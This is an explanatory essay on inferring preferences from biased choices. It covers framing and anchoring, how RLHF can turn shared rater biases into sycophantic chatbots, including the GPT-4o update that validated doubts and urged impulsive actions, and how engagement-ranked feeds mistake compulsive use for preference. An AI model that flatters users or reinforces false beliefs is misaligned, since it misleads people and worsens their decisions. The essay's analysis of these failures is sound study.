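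In Tversky and Kahneman's data, 22 percent chose the certain option despite the loss wording, so on these assumptions they would also have chosen it under the gain wording. Likewise, the 28 percent who gambled despite the gain wording would have gambled under either wording. Half of the students are therefore consistent, and 44 percent of those (22 of 50) prefer certainty. By the same calculation, 70 percent of people in the 2020 survey are consistent, and 52 percent of those prefer certainty.

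An equal mix of wordings gives 47 percent for the students instead of 44, because students who follow the wording split evenly and pull the average toward 50 percent. Goldin and Reck note that if officials tried to be fair by printing each of two wordings on half the ballots, this effect could change the result of a referendum that needs more than a simple majority.

The learner cannot tell from the data what the other half of the students prefer. If all of them prefer gambling, 22 percent of the whole group prefers certainty, and the share could be as high as 72 percent if all of them prefer certainty. To get a single figure, the learner has to make an assumption about them, such as that they prefer certainty at the same rate as the consistent students.

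Goldin and Reck used different assumptions to estimate how many employees preferred to join a pension plan, with data from the company whose automatic enrollment Madrian and Shea had studied. Of the employees whose decision did not depend on the default, 78 percent preferred to join. For those who followed the default, the estimate was 71 percent if they had the same preferences as employees in the first group of the same age, sex, race and income, but 56 percent if they followed the default because the decision mattered less to them. The second assumption seems at least as plausible as the first, so a learner should treat any single figure with caution.

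The method also depends heavily on the assumption that a frame pushes everyone the same way. Without it, the share of Tversky and Kahneman's students who prefer certainty could be anything from 0 to 94 percent. A consistent error also counts as a preference under this method, as Goldin and Reck acknowledge. For example, a present-biased smoker might choose the cigarette whatever the wording of the offer.

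### Good reasons to answer differently

Some reversals may not be errors. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argue that logically equivalent descriptions can give the listener different information, because speakers have reasons for choosing one over the other. Speakers tend to mention whatever has increased relative to a reference point. For example, a doctor may be more likely to say "85 percent of patients survive" rather than "15 percent die" if the treatment has a better survival rate than the usual one.

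Suppose that half of new treatments are better than the old one, and that doctors mention survival for 80 percent of the better treatments and 40 percent of the worse ones, and deaths for the rest. A patient should then give the treatment a 67 percent chance of being better after hearing about survival, but only 25 percent after hearing about deaths. The patient could sensibly choose the treatment in the first case and refuse it in the second, and a learner that dismissed the difference as bias would miss how much the patient wants the better treatment. The learner could test whether patients are inferring quality from the wording by telling them the old treatment's survival rate, or that a coin toss decided the wording. If they still respond differently to the two wordings, this inference is probably not the reason.

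Another possible explanation, which the psychologist David Mandel suggested, is that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" and "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400". On that reading, the certain option really is better in the first wording. *Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013) describes an experiment in which Mandel added the word "exactly" to the numbers. With the original wordings, 58 percent of people chose the certain option in the first and 26 percent in the second. With "exactly" added, the shares were 59 and 43 percent.

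That reduction could easily be due to chance, because Mandel had only about 38 people in each group. Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". A colleague who used the word in class exercises with 250 students got 63 and 25 percent. Some people may well read the numbers as minimums, but this doesn't seem to explain most of the effect.

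McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, further defend the reversals by arguing that people may have no preference between the two programs, which differs from valuing them equally. Someone who valued them exactly equally would choose the certain option if it saved one more person. Someone whose values are too imprecise to rank the programs might remain undecided even if the certain option saved 210 people instead of 200. Such a person still has to choose, and choosing based on the wording need not make either choice wrong. A learner could gradually raise the number saved for certain to see when the reversals stop, but this test would not show which explanation is right, because a strong bias could also survive a small improvement.

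### Why anchoring looks like a bias

Anchoring is the influence of an arbitrary number on a later judgment. For example, a shopper might be willing to pay $20 for a hat after writing down the number 80, but only $10 after writing down 15. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong calls anchoring one of the clearest biases, then asks how we can be so certain that it is not just "an odd reward function". A utility function that values hats more after high numbers would also predict the shopper's choices.

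One reason not to treat the number's influence as a preference is that shoppers do nothing else to satisfy it. People who like cold beer put it in the fridge, but shoppers don't look for high numbers before trying on a hat. Most shoppers would also disown the influence if they learned of it. Bernheim and Rangel argue from common sense that an arbitrary number isn't part of what the shopper buys. These are good reasons, but a learner that saw only the prices people paid couldn't use them.

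They are also less convincing for the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman believed that people would want their preferences not to depend on the frame. McKenzie and colleagues report that participants often see nothing unreasonable in giving different answers, and that arguments for and against consistency have little effect on their views. If a learner followed Armstrong's suggestion and counted something as a bias only when the person agreed at some level that it was one, it would have to accept many of these reversals as preferences.

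Even when the anchor is clearly irrelevant, the learner doesn't know what the hat is worth to the shopper. McKenzie and colleagues think someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having a more exact figure. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, an AI could buy the hat for $9 and turn it down at $21, but would have no guidance at $15. The AI could ask the shopper whether $15 is a fair price, but that number might then become the anchor.

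## Biased ratings in the training of chatbots

Chatbot developers learn what people value by asking them simple questions, usually which of two answers is better. For example, a rater might compare two replies to a user who thinks antibiotics cure colds, one that agrees and one that politely corrects the mistake. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns many such choices into a reward that scores any possible answer, then trains the chatbot to give answers with high scores.

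### How a shared bias becomes a reward

The score comes from a separate reward model, which developers fit to the ratings with the formula

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β·[r(A) − r(B)])

Here r is the reward, β is the reliability of the raters' choices, and logistic(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The equation is the noise-based formula for two options, so the reward model is a noise-based learner and can mistake a bias shared by most raters for a preference.

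Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer a reply that agrees with a user's mistaken claim about antibiotics over one that corrects it, because the agreeing reply sounds friendlier or because they share the mistaken belief. With β set to 1, the agreeing reply's reward is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the correction's. More ratings from similar people would not fix this. An agency-based learner could make the same mistake. If one rater picks the agreeing reply in 70 of 100 comparisons, the hypothesis that the rater values agreement scores 14.6 bits against coin flips.

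The second stage of training can magnify the bias, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In an idealized version of this stage, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(s·r), where r is the answer's reward and s is how strongly training favors high rewards, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the original chatbot agrees about antibiotics 20 percent of the time, it will agree 37 percent of the time with s = 1 and 95 percent with s = 5. The change is much smaller if the chatbot starts out nearly certain of the facts. A chatbot that originally agrees once in a thousand times will agree only about 6 percent of the time with s = 5.

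Training does not always make a chatbot agree more often, even when a majority of ratings favor agreement. Suppose raters compare each of ten agreeing replies with the same correction. For nine of them, 55 percent of raters prefer the agreeing reply, but only 5 percent prefer the tenth, which recommends a dangerous dose. The agreeing replies then have an average reward 0.11 below the correction's. If the chatbot was initially equally likely to give any of the ten, training that changed it only slightly would make it agree less often.

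Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. When the highest-scoring of several replies was picked, increasing the number of replies led to more agreement on those questions and less on the others.

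One proposal is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false statement. In theory, the right penalty stops training from increasing this kind of agreement and otherwise changes the chatbot as little as possible. But developers would need to know which statements are false and reliably detect agreement, which can be as subtle as a choice of emphasis.

### Giving suspect ratings less weight

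In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Tiffany Horter and colleagues try a more general remedy, which is to give each rating its own β. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rating then gets

β = logistic(k·(θ − D))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In their larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. A rating with a D of 0.3 therefore got a β of 0.95, and one with a D of 0.5 got 0.05, so the formula worked almost like a switch.

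The experiments used two sets of multiple-choice questions that researchers had designed to trigger biases. The BRU set has 205 questions on eight biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy, and the CogBias set has about 29,000 on 29 biases. For each question, Horter and colleagues paired a correct answer with one that fits the bias. They used no human raters, and simulated biased ones by labeling the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained reward models and then chatbots on these labels, and tested the chatbots on new questions.

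| Chatbot | Correct on CogBias | Correct on BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the ratings | 42.4% | about 41% |
| Trained with the same β for every rating | about 1.7% | 9–10% |
| Trained with a separate β for each rating | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The improvement over the original chatbot on the BRU test could be due to chance, because the test had only 21 questions, but the improvement on CogBias is far too large for that.

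A single β fails when there are three biased ratings for every correct one. The correct answer then gets the higher reward only if its rating has a β more than three times that of each biased rating, and changing β for all the ratings at once leaves their β values equal. The chatbots did about equally badly whether the fixed β was 0.1 or 1. Horter and colleagues also tried lowering β for tricky questions regardless of which answer the rater chose. Accuracy on BRU was then only 9.4 percent, because the correct ratings lost as much weight as the biased ones.

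With five biased ratings for every correct one, the method still worked, but less well, and accuracy on CogBias was 53.5 percent. However, there were always some correct ratings to learn from. If every rater had chosen the biased answer, lowering β could have weakened the learner's preference for that answer without showing which answer was right. The explicit error model for mug owners could learn from every student's choice because it estimated the effect of ownership and subtracted it. A low β only makes the learner ignore a rating, and doesn't indicate what the rater would have preferred without the bias. With two options, the learner might guess the other one, but a chatbot can answer most questions in many ways.

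Ignoring some ratings also changes whose tastes the chatbot learns. Raters who avoid statistical fallacies may have studied statistics, and they may like more technical explanations than most users do. Goldin and Reck's method has a similar drawback because it relies on people who choose the same option in every frame.

The detector also needs a standard for what counts as bias. These questions had known correct answers, which Horter and colleagues used to choose k and θ. They also used 20 labeled examples of each bias to identify the biases that the CogBias detector tended to score backwards, and reversed those scores. For the 21 biases that this detector recognized more than 85 percent of the time, training with separate βs raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four biases on which the detector did about as well as guessing, the gain was at most 1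 point.

There is no established correct answer to whether a reply should be warm or blunt. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defense of correcting for the sunk cost fallacy, but it is less convincing for loss aversion or framing effects, since researchers still disagree about whether those are errors.

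Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistencies systematically leaned in particular directions in two RLHF datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. The choice of which raters to exclude can therefore matter a great deal, although this result does not show that the remaining raters were right.

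### The GPT-4o update

The best-known example of the problem is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

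OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, its account does not show how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

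Before the release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured much the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. OpenAI has since called the decision wrong and promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even if users' ratings are good.

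### Whether people prefer flattery

Several experiments suggest that people like sycophantic answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two with 1,604 people in total. Participants in one experiment imagined being in a conflict, while those in the other discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. In both experiments, participants rated sycophantic responses about 9 percent higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. After sycophantic responses, they were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28 percent for the imagined conflicts and 10 percent in the live conversations.

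In another experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

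In other experiments, people did not prefer more sycophantic chatbots. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when the researchers made it more sycophantic than usual. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary model with two sycophantic versions and one that put accuracy first. Users found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary model.

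These findings are compatible if people like roughly as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already provide. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial inclination than against it, and they suggest this may be close to what users like best. The sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so the experiment compared normal agreement with less of it. A learner that fitted these ratings well would infer that people like moderate agreement, but even that amount made people less willing to apologize.

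Raters' preference for agreement seems fairly weak in the data that developers use for training. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human comparisons. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in all three. The gap was 10.6 percentage points for paid crowdworkers in the HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6 for volunteers on the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters from five countries. Leaving out ties, raters favored the more agreeable answer by about 1.4 to 1 in the first two datasets and 1.1 to 1 in the third, compared with the 3 to 1 that Horter and colleagues simulated.

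Much of this preference was reasonable, because the user was often right. The clearest sign of bias was in Chatbot Arena, where the difference was 23.4 points for moral claims that Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grading model judged invalid. In Community Alignment, the difference for such claims was −2.3 points. Developers might therefore reduce the bias by changing who rates the answers and what they ask raters to judge.

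Ratings from ordinary use are more worrying. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) covers more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. The most common way of distorting beliefs was sycophantic validation. Ratings were also above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not fit their values. Users often regretted those actions. A learner could use regret to discount some mistaken ratings, but it would miss those from users who still believe what the chatbot told them.

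These ratings do not necessarily shape the final chatbot. The researchers also used a standard preference model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts that invited such distortions. The proportion of harmful replies hardly changed, so the preference model neither favored them, as users seemed to, nor selected against them.

Some people who reward agreement are not making a mistake. Someone whose dog has just died may want comfort, not a discussion of whether they should have called the vet sooner, but someone who shows a chatbot their business plan probably wants to know if it will fail. Both may give reassurance a thumbs-up. The learner could tell them what the reassurance left out and ask for a new rating, just as it could tell Williams's gin drinker that his glass contains petrol. The dog's owner might well stand by the first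 rating, but the entrepreneur probably wouldn't.

### Does Kahneman-Tversky Optimization correct for loss aversion?

Most training methods treat departures from the best choice as noise, but one uses a formula from prospect theory. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a language model directly on answers labeled good or bad, without a separate reward model. It gives each answer the value

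v = w₁·logistic(c·(r − z)) if the label is good

v = w₂·logistic(c·(z − r)) if the label is bad

Here r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give this answer than it was before training. The reference point z is the average of r over the answers the model now gives, and c controls how quickly the value levels off. The weights w₁ and w₂ replace the loss-aversion coefficient λ. Training maximizes the average value, which makes good answers more likely relative to the reference point and bad ones less likely.

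An invented example shows how KTO differs from a method that corrects for loss aversion. Suppose a rater who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) reads an answer with a better explanation than expected (a gain of 3) and a clumsy joke (a loss of 2). The rater's total is 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, so the rater labels the answer bad. Without loss aversion, the total would be 3 − 2 = 1 and the label would be good. A method that corrected for loss aversion would estimate λ and infer that the answer was worth giving. KTO trains on the label as given and makes the answer less likely. Setting w₂ to 2 would push the model even further from the answer, because the rater's loss aversion would count twice.

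KTO therefore trains the model to satisfy people's loss aversion to the extent that the labels contain it. This is consistent with the stated aim of Ethayarajh and colleagues, which is to maximize the utility that people get from the model's answers. But by default the method adds no loss aversion of its own, because both weights are 1. They generally recommend giving good answers as a group between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones, which is the opposite of loss aversion. When they gave bad answers twice the weight, the model's score on a set of hard reasoning problems fell from 52.6 to 30.5 percent.

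They chose these weights because they worked well in tests, and did not measure any rater's λ. They also say that a formula for how people gamble with money almost certainly does not accurately describe how people judge text. On a set of math problems, a model trained with KTO scored 53.5 percent, compared with 40.0 percent for a popular method that learns from comparisons. This result is a good reason to train with the formula, but it does not show that the formula separates raters' values from their errors.

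KTO largely ignores examples that are very hard for the model to fit, some of which are mislabeled. This gives some protection against random mistakes but little against a bias that most raters share. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when raters disagree about two answers, the default version of KTO pushes the model toward the one the majority prefers. If 70 percent of raters like the reply that agrees about antibiotics, KTO will push the model toward that reply.

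## Feeds that learn compulsive use as preference

Chatbot developers ask people which answer is better, but recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos in a feed, learn mostly from engagement: what people click, how long they watch and when they come back. Someone who keeps watching videos they would rather have skipped leaves much the same record as someone who loves those videos.

The philosopher Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes four stages in filling a social media feed. The system removes or flags posts that break the platform's rules, narrows the rest (potentially millions) to about 500 that might interest the user, gives each of these a score, and then reorders the list so that, for instance, one account doesn't fill the top. The scores depend on predictions of what the user will do, based mainly on how similar users reacted to similar posts. Brown reproduces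 a simplified formula from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray:

value = Pr(like) + 3·Pr(comment) + 10·Pr(share) + 4·(expected viewing time) − 6·Pr(fake account) − 7·Pr(low-quality news) − 10·Pr(clickbait)

Suppose viewing time is measured in minutes. A quarrel that the user will probably read for 30 seconds, with a 5 percent chance of a like, 10 percent of a comment and 2 percent of a share, scores 2.55. A useful answer that takes six seconds to read, with a 20 percent chance of a like, 2 percent of a comment and 2 percent of a share, scores 0.86.

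These predictions could all be correct, but the positive weights assume that use reveals preference. They turn a forecast of what someone will do into a measure of what is good for them to see. The negative terms partly correct for this. The penalty for clickbait amounts to a crude explicit error model, because somebody has decided that clicks on such posts overstate what people want. Brown stresses that no real platform optimizes for engagement alone. But engagement is still the main component, according to *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), a paper by four researchers at Meta. It reports that most recommendation platforms use signals such as likes, shares and watch time as a proxy for utility.

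### Scrolling on after you have had enough

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform designed only to make its users better off but able to observe only their engagement. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading users, rather than from an advertising company's possible indifference to their happiness. A browser plugin that reordered a feed on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it had the same data.

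Like the dieter with the donut, their user has an impulsive system and a reflective one. After each item, the reflective system wants another with probability q. An item it wants is worth v on average, and every item takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. Once the reflective system has had enough, further items bring it nothing. But each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive system, which moves on to the next item before the reflective system can intervene. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness", as with potato chips. On average,

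session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

utility = (v−W)/(1−q) − W·p/(1−p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the scrolling afterwards. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5. With no moreishness, a session lasts two items and is worth 4. At p = 0.5 it lasts three items and is worth 3, and at p = 0.8 it lasts six items and is worth 0. If a platform tried increasingly moreish content, sessions could triple in length while the benefit to the user fell to zero.

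If p rises any further, the user stops visiting, because the reflective system, which decides whether to open the app, foresees what will happen. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". The platform's figures would peak just before the user left. Even then, the platform could not be sure what had gone wrong, because Becker and Murphy's rational addicts also quit abruptly.

Moreish content isn't always bad, because what appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If v rises from 3 to 3 + p in the same example, utility peaks at 4.17 per session when p is about 0.29. Up to that point, longer sessions mean happier users. Session length keeps growing until p reaches 0.85, where utility is again zero.

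Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the best content, the most engaging content is more moreish, or it holds the user's reflective interest for longer while giving less value per item, or both. The second can happen without temptation. For example, if a series of repair videos takes five episodes to explain what a better series explains in two, people who need the repair will watch all five. Maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing utility if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

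A platform can't tell which situation it is in from session lengths alone, but other data would help. In the example with p at 0.8, sessions that end after one item are worth 2 on average and those that last ten items are worth about −2.3, so a survey at the end of each session could reveal the problem. The platform could also suggest a break. If many people leave as soon as the suggestion appears, they probably had little reflective interest in staying. And if sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content may be driving away people who have something better to do.

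### Temptation and the alternatives

Kleinberg and colleagues' main model concerns how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, consider which item they choose, which suits Netflix or YouTube better than a continuous stream of short posts. Each item has an enrichment, which is what the user really wants to maximize, and a temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks whatever has the highest

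choice score = λ·enrichment + (1−λ)·temptation

Here λ is the weight on enrichment, not the loss-aversion coefficient. The user also has an off-platform alternative, which competes on the same terms.

Suppose λ is 0.25, a documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, and a comedy clip has an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 6. Their choice scores are 3.5 and 4.75. If the alternative is a walk with a choice score of 3, a user whose feed offers only the documentary watches it and gets an enrichment of 8. Adding the clip reduces this to 1, because the user picks the clip instead. The extra option would not harm someone who always chose what was best for them.

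Recommending only worthy items can also fail, because the user may not choose them. One of the three authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. In the example, if the alternative is an online casino with an enrichment of −2 and a temptation of 6, its score of 4 is higher than the documentary's, so the user gambles. The feed should then offer the clip. If the alternative is studying for an exam, the best recommendation may be something dull enough that the user studies instead.

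When a platform knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment, the best strategy is to offer the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for the chance that the user rejects it. Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and found that this strategy did better than ranking by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks. When the alternatives were worse than the platform's content, ranking by clicks also did better than ranking by ratings, because it kept people away from those alternatives. An engagement-ranked feed can therefore leave someone better off even though it misreads what they want.

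Real platforms don't observe enrichment. Anwar and colleagues estimate it by combining clicks with ratings, assuming that people weight enrichment more when rating something than when choosing it. If enrichment has a weight of 0.75 in ratings, the documentary scores 6.5 and the clip 2.25, the reverse of their order by clicks. Given both weights, a learner can solve for the documentary's enrichment of 8 and temptation of 2.

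The weights are hard to check, though. For a single user, the same scores would also result if ratings reflected only enrichment and clicks only temptation, which would make the documentary's enrichment 6.5. Both interpretations rank the documentary above the clip, but they differ on whether it is better than an alternative worth 7, and so on whether the platform should try to keep the user. Anwar and colleagues tested their method on real film ratings from MovieLens. However, they had to simulate which films users had seen recommended and assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings, so the test shows that the method can run on such data but not that it recovers what people value.

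### A simplified session

In an invented example simpler than either model, a feed can show tempting items or valued items. Each tempting item keeps the user for another item with probability 0.9 and leaves them worse off by 0.1. Each valued item keeps the user with probability 0.5 and leaves them better off by 0.5.

| Items | Average session length | Value per item | Average value per session |
|---|---|---|---|
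| Tempting | 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Valued | 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 | 0.5 | +1 |

A learner that scores content by session length rates the tempting items five times higher. The users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model would foresee the loss of 1 and stay away, so this example applies only to users who naively expect to watch just one or two items, or who open the app out of habit.

With β set to 1, a noise-based learner infers that continuing after a tempting item is worth ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, more than leaving. For valued items, it infers a difference of zero because the user leaves half the time. The true values are −1 for tempting items and +1 for valued ones. The error arises when the learner converts frequencies into values, because the formula assumes that slips are as likely to end a session too early as too late.

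An agency-based learner can mistake compulsive scrolling for a preference if it compares the user with someone who acts at random. A ten-item session contains nine decisions to continue. Someone who flipped a coin each time would last that long in only one session out of 512, so the hypothesis that the user values scrolling scores 9 bits. A two-item session of items the user does value scores only 1 bit. The comparison is misleading because the coin-flipper does not feel the pull of the videos. If the random user felt it too and continued with probability 0.9, 39 percent of sessions would last at least ten items, and the score would fall to 1.4 bits. As with nicotine, someone has to specify the strength of the pull for the learner.

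Kosoy's ADAM measure should give the scrolling a low score, as it did the snoozing. Most of the skill behind a long session is the recommender's, since it picked ten videos out of millions to suit this person. A learner that didn't separate the recommender's choices from the user's could attribute that skill to the user and infer that the user is pursuing long sessions very competently.

### Training on behavior that the feed caused

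A feed that mistakes compulsive use for preference immediately supplies more of the same content, whereas a learner that misreads a smoker's preferences from old records only produces a wrong estimate.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that mixing two kinds of content averages their parameters, and the same holds in the session example. If half the items are tempting, a session lasts 3.3 items and is worth 0.67. Every increase in the tempting share makes sessions longer but less valuable. When five-sixths of the items are tempting, a session lasts six items and is worth nothing. A platform that tested each increase by its effect on session length would approve every one and end up showing only tempting items.

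The user may also change. Suppose that after some months of this, scrolling has become a habit and a tempting item keeps the user with probability 0.95. Sessions now last 20 items and are worth −2. When the noise-based learner trains on the new data, its estimate for going on rises from 2.20 to 2.94. The new data seem to confirm its earlier estimate, although the feed produced the behavior they record. The feed also collects less and less evidence that could correct the mistake, because it now rarely shows the valued items.

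Kleinberg and colleagues leave habits out of their model and name them as a subject for later work. Brown and Agarwal (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, study a user whose past choices change how likely they are to choose each item, in a way the recommender doesn't initially know. The problem also extends outside entertainment. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, warn that a system that ranks restaurants or museums by past choices inherits people's biases and may amplify them. They cite research on "performative prediction", which found that when predictions change the behavior they predict, repeated retraining may never reach the outcome that is best for people.

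An economist could reply that tastes change, and that someone who has come to love short videos is no more mistaken than someone who has come to love opera. We can't refute this from the numbers alone. In the example, the sessions are bad for the user because I set the value of each item at −0.1, but a real feed's data doesn't include that value. Brown looks for the difference in what Frankfurt called second-order desires, which engagement data do not record.

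### Inferring value from return visits

Agarwal and colleagues propose looking at why people come back instead of what they do during a session. They assume that an impulsive session may tempt someone to return soon, but that the effect wears off quickly, whereas a useful session has a lasting effect. Their formula for how often a user visits at a given time is

rate of visits = μ + [sum over past sessions of a₁·c₁·exp(−c₁·s) + a₂·c₂·exp(−c₂·s)]

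Here μ is the rate of visits that no earlier session prompted, and s is the time since a given session. On average, that session directly prompts a₁ further visits through impulse and a₂ through utility. The effect of impulse fades at rate c₁, and the effect of utility fades at a slower rate, c₂. This model is a Hawkes process.

Suppose time is measured in days, with c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 1. A session of tempting items has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a session of valued items has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. Each session prompts an average of 0.5 return visits, so the two differ in the timing of those visits but not in a simple count. In the first six hours, the tempting session prompts 0.27 visits and the valued one 0.15. After the first day, the tempting session prompts only 0.04 more and the valued one 0.15.

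To learn which items have which effect, the method describes each item by a list of known features and each user by two unknown lists of weights, one for impulse and one for utility. It then estimates the weights, fading rates and μ that make the observed visit times most likely. The feed can then rank items by the utility weights alone.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data will identify both lists if the two fading rates differ, the sessions are varied enough, and what the user sees does not depend on when they visited before. An ordinary feed breaks the last condition whenever it updates its recommendations after a visit, so the proof does not cover the feedback loop described above.

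Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on data generated from their own formula. When they made impulse and utility point in somewhat different directions, ranking by the sum of the two, a stand-in for engagement, soon lost almost half the achievable utility, while their method lost practically none. But the method needed a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user, which a real person who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce. They suggest pooling users who behave alike, which would help if those users also value the same things.

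### Habits also bring people back

The method labels whichever effect fades more slowly as utility, without observing utility itself, so it works only if compulsion fades faster. But smokers go back to the same shop for decades, and someone could plausibly open a feed every morning for years without being glad of it.

Some habits would do the method little harm. If a person opens the app at breakfast whatever they saw the day before, most of those visits would count toward μ and would not affect the two lists of weights. Habits built by particular content are more harmful. Suppose the pull of the tempting items fades at a rate of 1 and that of the valued items at 4. The formula would fit the visits exactly as well as before, but the learner would label the habit as utility and fill the feed with tempting items. If the two effects faded equally fast, the learner could not separate them. In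 the simulations, the error in both lists was very high when the rates were equal.

The method would also undervalue useful content that doesn't bring people back. Someone who learns from a video how to fix a dripping tap has no reason to return until something else breaks, and a good job recommendation may end a person's visits to the site.

Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addictive behavior, and they accept that some users may keep returning even though a platform does not serve their goals. They cite evidence that utility and long-term retention go together, and they expect return visits, averaged over many users, to be a better guide than engagement. That may well be true, but an average does little to protect the people with the strongest habits, whom an engagement-ranked feed also misreads most. Agarwal and colleagues add that a platform should be careful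 about just maximizing daily visitors, since it could do so by making every session leave users wanting more.

A learner could test its labels by changing the cues without changing the content. If someone turns off notifications or moves the app off their phone's first screen, visits that depended on those prompts should drop sharply. Someone who values the feed would still look for it. The test is imperfect because someone with a strong enough habit would look for it too.

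## Evidence on social media self-control, and feeds built on other signals

The models of feed users show how a learner could mistake compulsive scrolling for a preference, but not how much scrolling is compulsive. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) estimated this with an experiment on 1,933 American adults, who kept a tracking app on their Android phones until late July 2020. At the start, the app recorded 153 minutes a day across Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Allcott and colleagues call all of this social media use, although some of the browsing was presumably something else.

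### Phone limits and payments

A random quarter of the participants received an offer of $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use during a three-week period, and learned of it three weeks before the period began. A separate random draw let 60 percent of participants set daily limits on each app, starting the next day. Once a user reached a limit, the app closed. Depending on the version, the user could extend the limit immediately, after a delay of 2 to 20 minutes, or not at all.

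The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent, while it lasted. In the three weeks after it ended, the same people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes less. The limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. The limits were optional, but 89 percent of the people offered them set limits tight enough to affect their use, and 78 percent still had such limits in the final weeks. By comparison, only 11 percent of the smokers in the Philippines opened a deposit account, but the account put their money at risk, which a phone limit does not.

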